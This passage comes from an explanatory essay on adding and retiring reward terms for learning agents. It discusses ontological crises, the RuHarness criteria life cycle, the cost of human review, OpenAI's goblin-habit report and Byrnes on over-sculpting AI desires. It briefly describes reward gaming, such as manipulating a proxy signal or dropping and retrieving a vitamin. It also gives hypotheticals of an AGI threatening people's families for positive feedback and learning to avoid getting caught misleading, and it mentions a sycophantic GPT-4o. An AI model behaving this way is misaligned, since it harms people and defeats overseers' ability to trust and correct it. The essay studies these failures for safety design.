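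De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this problem an ontological crisis, where an ontology is a model of what exists. One of the paper's examples is an agent that must keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent replaces classical physics with quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms, in which case the agent can't work out which states are good.

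As a remedy, de Blanc proposes translating each state of the new model into states of the old one, then applying the old values. A computer searches for translations in both directions that let each model reproduce the other's predictions about actions and observations as closely as possible.

In a small test, an agent believes it is in a four-cell corridor and wants to stand at the right-hand end, then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The best translation from ten searches matched the new ends with the old ends and split the new middle cell almost equally between the two old middle cells. The agent's goal therefore remained the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

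If the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four cells, the same translation would make the fourth of the five new cells worth 1 and the middle cell about 0.5, a value nobody chose. With vitamins and two kinds of berry, such a split could attach part of the reward to a useless berry. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc, and it is impractical for large models.

A designer could instead define the term on raw sensor readings, which don't change when the world model does. De Blanc objects that such a signal is only a proxy for what the designer wants in the world, and that an agent may manipulate it. A practical check is to keep labelled recordings, say 100 that contain vitamins and 100 that don't, and run the feature on them after every update of the world model. If it used to recognise 97 of the 100 vitamin recordings and now recognises 60, the system should suspend the term until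 someone repairs it. The recordings can't reveal mistakes about kinds of berry that the forager first encounters after the recordings are made.

### A life cycle for criteria

A system can give each addition a status that changes with the evidence, instead of treating it as permanent. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes RuHarness, which does this for language-model agents. Its criteria guide edits to the harness, the software that supplies the model's instructions, tools and memory. They don't form a training reward, and the model itself never changes.

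In each round, the agent attempts a set of tasks. A language model looks for patterns in the failures and turns them into criteria, such as "checks that the output file exists". A judge that can't see whether the task succeeded then marks each criterion as satisfied, violated or not applicable in every attempt.

A new criterion must first pass an entry check. RuHarness rejects it if it is inapplicable in more than 80% of attempts, if no failed attempt violates it, or if more than 90% of attempts violate it, including more than 90% of the successful ones. The next test is whether violations help to predict failure:

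$$P = \Pr(\text{failure} \mid \text{violated}) - \Pr(\text{failure} \mid \text{applicable})$$

For example, suppose the criterion about the output file applies to 100 attempts, of which 40 fail. The agent violates it in 30 attempts, and 24 of these fail. Then $P$ is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. After the entry check, a criterion moves between four states:

| State | Moves to | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Probation | Active | $P$ is above 0 |
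| Probation | Retired | No violations for four rounds |
| Active | Dormant | Violation rate below 5%, or a sustained rise in "not applicable" marks, for three rounds |
| Active | Retired | $P$ below 0.10 for three rounds |
| Dormant | Active | Violation rate reaches 15% |
| Dormant | Retired | Still dormant after four rounds |

To guide changes to the harness, RuHarness uses only active criteria, and at most the ten that score best on a cautious estimate of usefulness. It then tests up to three modified harnesses on separate validation tasks and adopts the best one only if the average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rises by more than 0.05. The gap between 5% and 15% stops a criterion from switching on and off with every small fluctuation, but retirement is permanent.

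With the model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, RuHarness averaged 53.7% on unseen tasks in five fields, compared with 44.2% for the original agent and 49.2% for the best competing method. With GLM-4.7-Flash, the three figures were 38.0%, 24.5% and 32.7%. The researchers also removed parts of the system and tested it again with the Qwen model:

| Version | Average on unseen tasks |
|---|---|
| Full system | 53.7% |
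| All ranked criteria, not just the top ten | 49.0% |
| No criteria | 45.8% |
| Initial criteria, never updated | 44.4% |

Outdated criteria did slightly worse than no criteria, though the 1.4-point difference could be due to chance. The evidence that selecting criteria helps is clearer. In the full pool, 29.9% of the eligible criteria had no positive diagnostic value, compared with 0.5% of those that RuHarness selected.

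These rules would need two changes before a reward function could use them safely. First, if a criterion covers a serious harm, one violation should be enough to reactivate it, and only a person should be able to retire it. Under the existing rules, if a model recommends freezing insulin once in 1,000 answers, a criterion against that advice would soon become dormant and then retire, unless the harm became 150 times as common in the meantime. The variance filter misses rare harms in a similar way, but sooner.

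The second change is to keep a penalty's coefficient after it has corrected a fault, until the designer has evidence that the forager no longer needs it. When RuHarness makes a criterion dormant, the improved harness stays in place. But if a reward system made the pond penalty dormant once the forager stopped polluting, the forager would lose its reason to take the longer route. It would drift back to the pond, the penalty would return, and the cycle could repeat indefinitely.

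### The cost of human approval

The earlier false-alarm calculation gave about 500 alarms in 10,000 seconds, which is less than three hours. If a person spends five minutes on each alarm, the review takes about 42 hours, so keeping up with a single forager would require fifteen reviewers working continuously.

Filtering therefore has to come before review. If grouping and trials reduce the 500 alarms to ten proposals, a person can review them in 50 minutes. But the filter then becomes part of the objective, because the forager can never acquire a reward term for anything the filter discards. For example, a filter that passes only alarms followed by a change in the forager's energy would discard every alarm about the pond. The reviewers might approve only excellent terms and never learn that a term for pollution was missing.

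Reviewers can inspect a random sample of the discarded alarms, but a sample can easily miss the few that matter. Reviewing 20 of the 490 discarded alarms takes another 100 minutes, and if five of the 490 matter, the sample has only about a 19% chance of including any of them. The designer should also test the filter with known cases, such as a recording of a polluted pond, to see whether they reach a reviewer. These tests are more important when the agent can provoke additions, because it then also influences which alarms enter the filter.

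### Why deleting a term is not enough

A reward term changes the policy during training, and deleting the term later does not undo those changes. If the resulting habit reduces reward from the remaining terms, further training on those terms may gradually remove it. For instance, the log-striking forager gives up 2 in reward from food and offspring, so it would gain by stopping. If a habit doesn't reduce the remaining reward, the forager has no incentive to drop it.

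OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents a harmless case in detail. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI traced much of this to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, this reward tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem.

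The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. OpenAI had applied the reward only to that personality, yet during training mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the personality prompt. OpenAI also found many examples with such mentions in the data used for later training, some of which came from the models' own answers. The habit could therefore pass to a new model that had never received the reward.

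OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to discourage mentions of goblins. Such an instruction can suppress a habit quickly but doesn't remove it from the model.

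To undo an addition properly, the designer must be able to return to the whole system as it was before, not just to the old list of terms:

1. Save the policy, value function, world model and reward scaling before each addition.
2. Record which version of the reward function was in use when the agent gathered each piece of experience.
3. If the term proves harmful, restore the saved versions and recalculate the rewards in any stored experience.
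4. Remove examples of the unwanted habit from data that will train other agents.
5. Review every later addition. A term for a sound may exist only because an earlier term taught the forager to strike logs.
6. Train again with the additions that pass this review.

If the system saves a copy every day and someone discovers the fault after twelve days, the forager loses up to twelve days of learning. When OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, it first changed the model's instructions to reduce the harm, then took about 24 hours to restore the previous version fully. Restoring a saved copy can't clean a polluted pond or revive a dead forager, however, so careful review before adding a reward term matters most for agents that live only once.

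### Too much updating and too little

Rollback and expiry both limit how far new rewards can change an agent. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes argues that such limits replace one danger with another. The essay considers a hypothetical brain-like AGI (artificial general intelligence) in which one part learns about the world while another keeps adjusting the AGI's desires to match a reward function.

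If the adjustment continues for long enough, the desires fit the reward function too well, including its mistakes. Byrnes calls this over-sculpting. For example, an AGI rewarded for positive human feedback might learn to get it by threatening people's families. Switching off the adjustment prevents further over-sculpting but leads to under-sculpting. The remaining desires then depend on the order in which the AGI happened to learn things. More seriously, concepts such as "human flourishing" change as the AGI learns more about the world, as in an ontological crisis, and the AGI may extend them to new situations in ways that people would reject.

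Stopping early is not a simple fix, because the AGI may learn the wrong desire first. Byrnes doubts that "don't be misleading" is simpler to learn than "don't get caught being misleading". The second desire is more closely tied to how people visibly react, so the AGI might learn it first, and stopping early would then preserve it.

A commenter replies that current language models already reason well about somewhat unfamiliar moral cases, which suggests that learned concepts may extend better than Byrnes fears. Byrnes had already answered a similar objection by arguing that the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, so even strange imaginary cases may resemble a language model's training data. They disagree partly about what counts as unfamiliar, and success on today's examples can't settle that.

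Byrnes discusses a fixed reward function, but the dilemma applies at least as strongly to one that grows. If training continues, every added term gives the forager something new to exploit. If the designer freezes the forager's values instead, the forager may keep seeking vitamins long after they stop working. Byrnes offers no solution but suggests that selective updates can help. In Byrnes's account of human compassion, for instance, people learn what others feel mainly when those others are present, and don't unlearn it when they are absent. Similarly, a designer could update the vitamin coefficient only after encounters in which the forager's sensors directly measured the effect on its energy.

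### A review of the vitamin term

The table applies these checks to a proposed reward of 0.4 per vitamin for a forager that earns 10 a day from its original reward terms. The limits are illustrative, and a designer would have to adjust them to the agent and the possible harm.

| Check | For the vitamin term | Reject, suspend or remove the term if |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Help a short-sighted forager learn that vitamins lead to offspring | A longer horizon would achieve the same without it |
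| Feature | Net change in vitamins held, grouped with any similar terms | The forager can earn reward by dropping and retrieving one vitamin |
| Scoring trial | Score 20 separate encounters without training on them | Energy does not rise after most of them |
| Training trial | Train one copy of the policy with the term and one without | The copy with the term eats too little to survive when vitamins run out |
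| Share of reward | All additions together earn at most 2.5 a day, or about six vitamins if this is the only one | Reward from the original terms falls after the addition |
| Meaning | Test the feature on labelled recordings after each update of the world model | It starts to miss vitamins or to count other objects |
| Approval | A person sees the trial results and a sample of the discarded alarms | The reviewer cannot explain why vitamins deserve a reward |
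| Expiry | Review after 30 days, or at once if ten vitamins in a row supply no energy | Nobody renews it |
| Rollback | Save the whole system before adding the term, and name someone who can restore it | No tested copy exists |
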